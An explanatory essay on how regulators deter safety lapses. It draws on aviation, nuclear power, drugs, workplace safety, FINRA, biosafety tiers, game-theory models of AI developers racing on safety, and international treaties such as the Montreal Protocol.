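The FAA did not know enough before the first crash, but by the second it had an alarming estimate of the risk and still accepted it. More information from Boeing would have helped only if the agency was willing to act on it. Congress had encouraged the FAA to rely on manufacturers and passed a law extending delegation to them only weeks before the Lion Air crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

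Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA has to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with that employee's work can be fined. Before it delegates approval of a new or unusual feature, the FAA must check the critical assumptions about how pilots will react.

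On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing and ineffective oversight by the FAA. The 2020 law had mainly reformed how designs are approved, but this mistake happened in manufacturing.

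The FAA responded by limiting 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It had already taken back from Boeing the issuing of final safety certificates for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In 2025 the agency gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to approve work on the FAA's behalf. That September it began letting Boeing issue final certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s again, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

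### Rules that cost more than they save

A regulator can also be too strict. Suppose a new safety requirement for reactors prevents one death every ten years, but is so expensive that an electricity company burns coal instead, and the smoke kills 20 people a year. The requirement then causes 200 deaths for each one it prevents. A nuclear regulator may never notice, because its accident statistics don't include people killed by coal smoke.

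American reactors became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Some changes the NRC ordered after Three Mile Island applied to plants that were already half built, so companies had to tear out finished work while paying high interest on their loans. But Jessica Lovering and colleagues showed in 2016 that costs were already rising steeply before the accident. Costs fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors.

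In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 to stricter safety requirements. The true share may be higher, because regulation can also cause costs that seem unrelated to it, such as the wages of workers waiting for an inspector. But costs can also rise for other reasons. Two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The design was incomplete when construction began, suppliers had little experience, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

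Detailed rules can also hold back new technologies. The NRC wrote most of its requirements for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies with other designs have had to ask for exemptions or explain why a requirement does not apply, which makes their designs harder to license even if they are safer.

The harm from delay is easiest to see with medicines. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. After the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the law had cost patients more than it had saved them. But new drugs also became scarcer in other countries, so the law probably did not cause the whole fall.

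Critics of the FDA complained of a "drug lag" because British patients often got new medicines years earlier than Americans. One was practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in Britain in 1970. By the mid-1970s, doctors had found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it. The delay protected Americans from practolol, but it also kept them waiting for similar drugs that turned out to be safe and saved lives.

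### Letting an industry write the first rules

Because early rules can be wrong and hard to change, some people would let a new industry regulate itself at first. An industry can use its better knowledge of the technology to keep its standards up to date. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, reviews many of its standards at least every five years.

Standards can also help an industry grow. When Baltimore burned in 1904, fire engines arrived from other cities with hoses that did not fit the city's hydrants. The country had more than 600 kinds of hose coupling, and after the fire the fire service's standards body worked with the government on a national standard. A century later, California planned a network of filling stations for hydrogen cars before anyone had written a comprehensive safety code for hydrogen, so each station's builders had to work out the safety requirements with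 local officials. The plan called for 250 stations, but after years of work and $125 million of public money, California had about 50. High costs and a shortage of customers also held the project back, so better standards might not have saved it.

The internet developed largely under technical standards that engineers wrote for themselves. Companies using hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock, followed the American Petroleum Institute's standards while many states still had few rules for it. States later wrote many of these standards into law.

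Government was involved in all of these industries. The US military paid for the network that became the internet, and a federal laboratory supplied the risk models used to set safe distances between hydrogen tanks and buildings. This resembles the arrangement that worked for steam boilers on land.

In *Regulatory Obstacles to Innovation*, an essay from the free-market Cato Institute, Singleton argues that government should do much less. She says competition punishes bad service, so most companies need no outside standards. She adds that when officials pressure an industry to regulate itself, they impose many of the costs of regulation without its safeguards, such as formal procedures and public accountability. This is a fair warning about vague threats from government. But her main examples of successful self-regulation, such as kosher food labels and safety marks on electrical appliances,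 mostly protect the people who buy the product, not third parties.

The case for waiting also depends on how bad the first accident could be. Suppose leaving an industry alone brings $2 billion a year in extra benefits, but each year there is a 1 percent chance of a serious accident that a good rule would prevent. If the accident would cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year, well below the benefits of waiting, and lawmakers can use what they learn to prevent the next accident. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, which exceeds the benefits, and lawmakers may learn too late for the lesson to be of much use.

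An explosion at a hydrogen station would be terrible, but it would affect one neighbourhood, and engineers could redesign the other stations. Fracturing fits this pattern less well because polluted groundwater is harder to repair. None of these technologies could plausibly kill millions of people in a single accident, so their history is weak evidence on whether to let a laboratory that works with pandemic viruses write its own rules. For a hazard like that, society needs a binding rule before the first accident, even if the rule is crude and officials later have to correct it.

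### Making regulators harder to capture

The commission on Deepwater Horizon wanted an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, with a technically qualified director serving a fixed term of five or six years. Separating safety from promotion has precedents. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department after Piper Alpha. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, and the commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation, as Weaver notes in a law review article. But European regulators differed from MMS in several ways, so separation alone can't explain the difference in death rates.

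Removing a regulator's duty to promote its industry is not enough on its own to prevent failure. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the agency still approved MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, two decades later. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power when it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant postpone its inspection.

A regulator also needs money and people who understand the technology. The commission proposed funding offshore safety regulation through industry fees, which then covered only about 3 percent of the regulator's budget, and paying engineers on a scale like the NRC's. The FDA's experience suggests that the conditions attached to fees matter more than the fact that industry pays them, although such funding seems to invite capture. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return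 the agency has accepted deadlines. Review time for a typical new drug fell by about half.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. The extra staff funded by company fees probably helped, while the deadlines may have encouraged some hasty approvals. A law can require the fees without letting companies negotiate the deadlines.

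The best evidence on paid inspectors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show which one mattered most. The new system worked partly because anyone with the right instrument could check a reading, whereas few people outside Boeing could have checked its assessment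 of MCAS.

Independent accident investigators can examine the regulator as well as the company. The NTSB has been fully separate from the Transportation Department since 1975. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and the FAA may reject its recommendations, but it has no approvals of its own to defend. That made it easier for the NTSB to criticise the FAA over the door plug. Investigators also need legal powers. The Deepwater Horizon commission could not compel witnesses to testify, a limit its staff overcame partly by persuasion.

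Investigators normally start work after something has gone wrong. Aviation investigators also examine many incidents in which nobody dies, so engineers can fix a weakness before it kills anyone. Where the worst accident is irreversible, near misses may be the only events that come early enough to learn from, which is why the commission wanted oil companies to report them publicly.

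## Combining publicity, industry bodies and law

A regulator that publishes what its inspectors find can make a firm pay twice. The firm pays the fine, and it may also lose customers, lenders or workers who read about the lapse. Let q be the chance that a lapse comes to light, F the legal penalty and V the future business the firm would lose. The firm takes a precaution that costs c if

c < q × (F + V)

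Consider again the firm that would lose $400 million in future business if it were caught skipping a $10 million precaution. With a 0.5 percent chance of discovery, skipping the precaution costs only $2 million on average. Adding a $50 million fine raises that to just $2.25 million. But if government-funded inspectors also raise the chance of discovery to 10 percent and publish their findings, skipping costs $45 million on average. Customers impose most of that penalty, because $40 million of it is lost business.

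Inspections would deter firms much less if the results were secret. If the regulator collected the fine privately, the firm would face a 10 percent chance of losing $50 million but still only a 0.5 percent chance of losing its customers. Skipping would cost it $7 million on average, less than the $10 million it would save. The law matters most when reputation gives firms little reason to be careful. If the victims were strangers and V were zero, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter skipping.

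F and V together can't exceed what the firm is worth. Suppose the $600 million chemical company could make a process safe for $100 million a year, sparing its neighbours $1 billion a year in expected harm. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the company would never spend more than $60 million, however large the fine or angry its customers. To make the precaution worthwhile for the company, inspectors would have to catch the lapse more than one time in six, and they might catch it only after the disaster. A licence avoids both problems because the authority refuses permission until it has seen the precaution, so a company that can't afford the precaution never starts.

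### Shaming employers

Most American workplaces are very unlikely to be inspected. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts made about 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 percent of 8 million workplaces. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press. David Michaels, who took over the agency later that year, called this "regulation by shaming".

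OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay below it. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but far more likely to appear in the news. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference in publicity to measure its effect on other employers. He looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

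Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. The regional offices did not always follow the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a 73 percent fall from the average of 2.3. Within 50 kilometres, Johnson still found about 0.7 fewer violations.

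Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The estimate of 1.7 is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from about 0.4 to 2.9. But even the low end would be a worthwhile effect for a one-page press release.

Employers seem to have feared their workers more than their customers. Johnson found that a press release led to a large improvement nearby where unions were strong, but none where they were weak. Organised workers can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, while workers without a union may only be able to leave. The effect was also larger where the main newspaper was a small local one, which was more likely to print the story. Like the research on financial misconduct, the union finding suggests that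 publicity works when the people at risk have some power over the firm.

Fines can frighten other firms in the same way. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. After a regulator fined one mill for water pollution, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The average fine was only $48,000, so the fines probably worked by making managers think they were more likely to be fined themselves. The estimate rests on only 24 fines.

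Publicity has also helped where customers could not switch suppliers. When American water suppliers had to tell households about the quality of their drinking water, violations of health standards fell by about a third, according to Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023). It made little difference whether the supplier published the report, posted it online or mailed it to each home. Ohio required factories to put up signs where their waste pipes emptied into rivers. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* reports that violations fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8 percent. Legal limits already applied in both cases, so residents who saw a problem could complain to an official with the power to act.

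An agency can stop publicising violations whenever it likes, though a law requiring publication would make that harder. OSHA stopped issuing enforcement press releases early in Donald Trump's first term, according to the construction magazine ENR. It issued none in the first weeks of his second, as Humber (2025) reported in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*. By early 2026, enforcement releases were appearing again in OSHA's *News Releases*. Inspections also fell by 20 percent in 2025, and fines for severe violations by 42 percent, according to figures from six senators in Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026).

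### Confidential reports in aviation

Publicity gives people a reason to hide their mistakes, which keeps others from learning from them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

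The FAA responded with a system for reporting such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Its analysts remove the names and alert the industry to new hazards. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

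The FAA gives up little deterrence in return, because nobody would otherwise have discovered most of these mistakes. With q close to zero, the threat of a penalty did little to prevent them. Binding rules still apply to everything else. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the NTSB, and the FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft.

NASA has received well over a million reports. They can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Nor can anyone separate the system's effect on safety from that of better aircraft and training. Reports are useless unless somebody acts on them. In late 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, American pilots reported that the aircraft had unexpectedly pitched down, and one complained that its manual left out important information. The incidents seem not to have involved MCAS, the software behind the crashes,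 but the pilot was right about the manual.

### Programmes that firms may join

Governments also invite firms to do more than the law requires. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. More than a thousand joined, and releases had halved a year early. But the agency counted cuts made since 1988, before the programme began, and the law was already phasing out some of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. In 2006 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded those chemicals and found little evidence that the programme had reduced releases in most industries.

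Reviews of such programmes suggest that they typically produce small gains. In 2007, Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compiled studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and put the usual improvement at around 5 percent. In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of earlier studies and found that participants had improved no more than other firms. The programmes may still have spread useful methods to non-participants, which comparisons between the two groups would miss.

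In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) is more hopeful about rewards for safety, such as tax credits, government contracts and public honours. He points to an OSHA programme that gives exemplary workplaces a flag to fly and a listing on its website. Members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but OSHA admits only workplaces that already have good records, so the figure is weak evidence that the programme reduces injuries.

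Arbel's better argument is about political timing. Legislators who oppose new rules may agree to a tax credit, and the research it pays for could supply the standards that a later law needs. A reward also gives a firm more to lose if someone catches it being careless. Officials still have to check that the firm deserves the reward, which takes the same kind of inspector as enforcing a rule.

### The enforcement pyramid

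In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine cooperation with punishment. A regulator starts by persuading a firm to fix a problem. If the firm doesn't respond, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator becomes lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid with persuasion at the broad base, because most cases should end there.

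An agency can save money by visiting firms before it prosecutes them. Suppose inspectors find 100 firms breaking a rule, and 90 of them would comply after a visit that costs the agency $1,000. Prosecuting a firm costs $100,000. Prosecuting all 100 would cost $10 million, while visiting them all and prosecuting only the ten that still didn't comply would cost $1.1 million. The saving depends on the agency's willingness to prosecute, however. If firms learn that it never does, some of the 90 will start ignoring the visits too.

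A regulator that prefers persuasion can also gradually be captured by the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to take part in its negotiations with the industry.

Tests partly support the idea. In Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing homes in the early 1990s, homes improved if their inspectors believed in expressing disapproval while treating managers with respect, and got worse if the inspectors believed in treating managers as wrongdoers. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker surveyed Australian businesses that had dealt with the competition regulator. In 2009 they reported some evidence that compliance improved when the regulator matched its response to the firm's behaviour, but the effects were modest.

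Shimshack and Ward found that formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on paper mills' compliance, which casts doubt on the lower steps of the pyramid. Informal persuasion may have worked better, and an order may matter more to a firm that expects a fine to follow. Still, a regulator that stays on the lower steps for years probably achieves little.

The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted criticism and a $200,000 fine, but replaced its president after the NRC moved to the upper steps of the pyramid and shut the plant. The NRC could do this because other power stations could supply the electricity. When a firm provides something the public can't do without, everyone knows the regulator will hesitate to close it, so the pyramid needs severe penalties short of closure.

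The pyramid also depends on the regulator having a chance to act again if a warning fails. An inspector can give a restaurant a week to clean a dirty kitchen, but a laboratory that lets a pandemic virus escape will have done the damage before the regulator can send a warning.

### An industry body that can expel its members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, is the leading example of supervised self-regulation. It is a private corporation registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under a 1934 law, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and punishes violations. The SEC must approve its rules. At the end of 2025 FINRA had 3,184 member firms, according to InvestmentNews'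 *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, FINRA has clear legal authority to expel members, and it uses that authority. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* reports that it expelled one firm and barred the firm's co-founders, and that it fined UBS Financial Services $20 million for weak controls against money laundering. Expulsion in effect shuts a firm out of the securities business, as the law firm WSHB notes in *Challenging FINRA's Authority*.

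Reputation alone would do little to stop money laundering, which mostly harms people who are not the broker's customers. British research found that fines for it did not hurt a firm's share price. An industry body with legal backing can punish such harm even when customers ignore it. In 2025, FINRA collected more in fines for money laundering than for any other offence, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026).

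FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from more than 1,300 in 2015. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the total it ordered firms to pay in fines and repayments rose by 77 percent in a year, to $154 million. Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better, that FINRA is concentrating on bigger offences or that it has become more lenient, and the totals can't show which.

FINRA's record on misconduct is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those had offended more than once. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. The researchers used the disciplinary histories that FINRA publishes, which any customer can check for free, though evidently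 many don't.

Giving a private body this much power raises a constitutional problem. In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the firm Alpine Securities, and later tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not do so until the SEC had reviewed the decision. American law generally requires a public authority to supervise a private body that regulates on its behalf (National Law Review, *Alpine v. FINRA Big News*, 2024). FINRA changed its rules to match the ruling, and a lower court later dismissed Alpine's wider challenge to its authority (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). Anyone copying this model, as some have proposed for AI companies, has to give a public agency final authority over the private body's decisions.

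The SEC tried a much weaker arrangement with the largest investment banks. It regulated their brokerage arms but had no legal power over the parent companies. In 2004 it offered to supervise the whole group if a bank agreed. The banks had two reasons to accept. European authorities would otherwise have demanded a say, and the SEC let the banks' brokerage arms use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

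| | FINRA | The SEC's investment bank programme, 2004–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that serve the public | Optional |
| Who sets the rules | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The SEC, for banks that agreed to them |
| Power over members | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Little legal power over the parent company |
| Leaving | The firm has to stop dealing with the public | The bank could withdraw and stay in business |

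The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had noticed Bear Stearns's heavy exposure to mortgages and had not made the bank reduce it. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers in September. That month the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying that the crisis had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". But Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, had failed the day before. A supervisor with the power to act that compulsory membership gives may still fail to see a crisis coming.

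### Strict rules for the few worst hazards

Regulators can't license every workplace, and most workplaces don't need licensing. Tiering means applying strict rules to the few most hazardous activities and relying on publicity, liability and ordinary inspection for the rest. Unlike in the enforcement pyramid, the strict rules apply before regulators have seen how a firm behaves.

Biologists have long matched their precautions to the danger of the microbe. American guidelines set out four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill, and scientists can handle them on an open bench. Level 3 covers germs such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can spread through the air and cause serious disease. Level 4 covers Ebola and similar viruses, and requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

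The levels are mostly advice, though funders make following them a condition of grants. The binding rules apply to "select agents", a government list of about sixty dangerous germs and toxins. A laboratory must register before it holds any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Since 2012, a subset that includes Ebola and anthrax has had extra security requirements. Fewer than 250 organisations are registered, so inspectors can visit all of them regularly. Tiering therefore raises q most where a lapse would do the most harm.

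But officials have to decide which activities belong in the strict tier, and they usually rely on something easy to check, such as what a boat is used for or what a germ is called. The steamboat law of 1852 exempted ferries and tugs, whose boilers could also explode. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Smallpox is on the American list but horsepox isn't, although the same method could help someone make smallpox.

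Another weakness was that the strict rules exempted anthrax that a laboratory had killed, because dead spores are harmless. In 2015 investigators discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had for about a decade been sending out supposedly dead samples that contained live spores. The samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Drawing the line too widely can also hold back research that might lead to vaccines. After the rules became stricter in 2002, scientists published far fewer papers on anthrax and Ebola per dollar of funding, according to a 2010 study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues. Regulators could revise the list often, or define the strict tier by what an organism can do instead of by its name. The government moved partly toward the second approach in 2021, when it added deliberately created hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19.

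### When does regulation help in a race?

Competition can undermine all these arrangements, because a careful firm may lose the market to a faster rival before anybody discovers the rival's lapse. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this problem for AI developers in *To regulate or not*, again with evolutionary game theory. Two teams race towards a large prize, and each can either pay for safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them makes a team faster but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

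Suppose unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, and the chance of a setback is 60 percent. In the model's main example, the prize is worth 100 per round of work to a safe team that wins it alone, and 150 to an unsafe one, which finishes sooner. Teams that tie share the prize. Leaving out small costs and earnings along the way, the average results are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
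|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team earns | 60 | 30 |

Each team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But they earn 30 each when both are unsafe and would earn 50 each if both were safe, so a rule that made both safe would leave both better off.

With a 20 percent chance of a setback, two unsafe teams would earn 60 each, so the same rule would leave each of them 10 worse off. With a 90 percent chance, an unsafe team would earn only 15 against a safe rival, and safe conduct would spread without a rule. If an unsafe team is s times as fast as a safe one, regulation helps when the chance of a setback is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

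| Chance of a setback, if s = 1.5 | Better for the two teams together | What teams end up doing | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Over-regulation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Hardly needed |

These results apply to a short race for a prize far larger than the earnings along the way. In a long race, safe conduct is more common, and Han and colleagues found cases where society would gain from encouraging more risk. When more teams compete in a short race, regulation is necessary under a wider range of conditions, because any one unsafe team can win.

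A regulator rarely knows the chance of a setback in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines a scheme in which teams choose whether to promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that then breaks it is slowed down as punishment. A team that never promised can take risks freely.

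This worked better in the model than punishing every unsafe team. At low risk, teams declined to promise and raced ahead. At intermediate risk, teams that promised, kept their word and punished cheats did best, so unsafe conduct became rarer. The results were similar whether the rival or an outside institution punished the cheats. But if punishment hurt the punisher almost as much as the cheat, some teams made promises and broke them. The model also assumes that teams find out about every breach and can punish it.

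Both models measure society's welfare by the average earnings of the teams. The 2019 paper also considers setbacks that hurt both racers, but neither model includes harm to anyone outside the race. Much of the case against over-regulation depends on that assumption. With a 20 percent chance of a setback, two unsafe teams earn 20 more between them than two safe ones. If their setbacks harm the public by more than 20 on average, society loses by letting them race. Because teams are free to refuse the promise, the most reckless team can then harm outsiders without breaking it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, whereas several AI developers might share the market.

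Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with about 340 people in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. Their rival's progress and choices mattered more, and they tended to choose the unsafe option when they were falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they studied people playing for small sums, not companies. Even so, the result suggests that a larger private penalty may not slow a firm that is falling behind its rival.

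When two firms compete, penalties might work better if they applied to both and reflected the harm to everyone else. In a model of two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that both slow down more readily if they treat society's losses as their own. Fines and damages can make firms do that, but only up to the amount they can pay.

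## Rules between states: ozone, chemical weapons and germ weapons

A government can make two racing firms slow down only if it has power over both. If one of them is abroad, a strict rule at home may put the foreign firm ahead or cause the domestic firm to move. Martin Cline, for example, tested his unapproved gene therapy abroad.

Governments can close such gaps with a treaty, but no higher authority can fine a state that breaks it. No state has to join, and members can usually withdraw. A treaty therefore has to make compliance in each member's interest.

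### Why a treaty may stay small

The economist Scott Barrett modelled this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose 100 countries pollute the same air. Cutting pollution costs a country $10 billion a year and brings every country, including itself, $3 billion in benefits. If all 100 made the cut, each would be $290 billion better off, but a country that acted alone would lose $7 billion. A treaty among four countries is worthwhile, because each would pay $10 billion and receive $12 billion. If one of them left, the other three would receive only $9 billion each and would stop too, so nobody leaves. A fifth country would net $5 billion by joining, but it gets $12 billion by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members. Barrett's models are more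 general, but they also imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A penalty can change this. Let c be the yearly cost of complying, b the country's own benefit from its compliance, q the chance that others discover a breach, and P the penalty they impose. A country complies if

c < b + q × P

The condition for obeying an industry code had the same form. In the example, b is $7 billion less than c. Suppose every member puts a tariff on outsiders' goods that costs each outsider $100 million a year. Everyone can see who has joined, so q is one. Twenty members' tariffs cost an outsider $2 billion, which isn't enough to make it join. But once the treaty has more than 70 members, the tariffs cost over $7 billion and all the remaining countries want to join.

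Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### The least careful country

*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) distinguishes problems whose solution depends on everyone's combined effort from those whose solution depends on whoever does least. Protecting the ozone layer depends on combined effort. If nine of ten equal polluters stop, nine tenths of the damage stops. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, because the virus could spread again from anywhere it survived. The world still eradicated it by 1980. Every government wanted to be rid of the disease, so richer countries had good reason to pay for vaccination in poorer ones.

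Laboratory accidents can belong to either group. Suppose ten countries each have a laboratory with a 1 percent yearly chance of releasing a pandemic virus. The chance of at least one release is nearly 10 percent a year. If nine countries adopt rules that make their laboratories a hundred times safer, that chance falls to about 1.1 percent, and almost all of the remaining danger comes from the tenth country. But if the nine laboratories move to the tenth country to avoid the rules, the chance returns to nearly 10 percent. How well a partial treaty works therefore depends largely on how easily the activity can move.

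Three treaties show how governments have dealt with these problems.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Making and consuming CFCs and similar chemicals, in stages | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Making or keeping germ weapons (a 1925 treaty bans their use) |
| Who checks | Members report their own figures; scientists measure the air | International inspectors | No standing body |
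| What happens on breach | Usually help first, then possible loss of funding or trade | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN Security Council | A complaint to the Security Council |
| Record | Members have ended about 99 percent of production and consumption | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, but Syria kept using chemical weapons | Few known programmes, but one was enormous |

### How the world gave up CFCs

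Manufacturers once used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but CFCs from other countries could still damage the ozone above America. The Montreal Protocol at first required members to halve their consumption. Later amendments ended almost all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

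Complying with the treaty was unusually attractive. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $3.5 trillion in benefits over several generations, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have exceeded $1.3 trillion, so for Americans the benefit b was greater than the cost c without any penalty. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

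Trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. The treaty took effect only after countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so non-members faced a large bloc from the start.

China and India stayed out of the treaty at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, and both countries joined soon afterwards. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

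The treaty may deserve less credit for the earliest cuts. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries mostly made cuts that were already in their interest. Self-interest explains less of the later cuts, when poorer countries gave up CFCs with the fund's help.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, had risen by about 25 percent since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was probably making it illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half the increase to eastern China.

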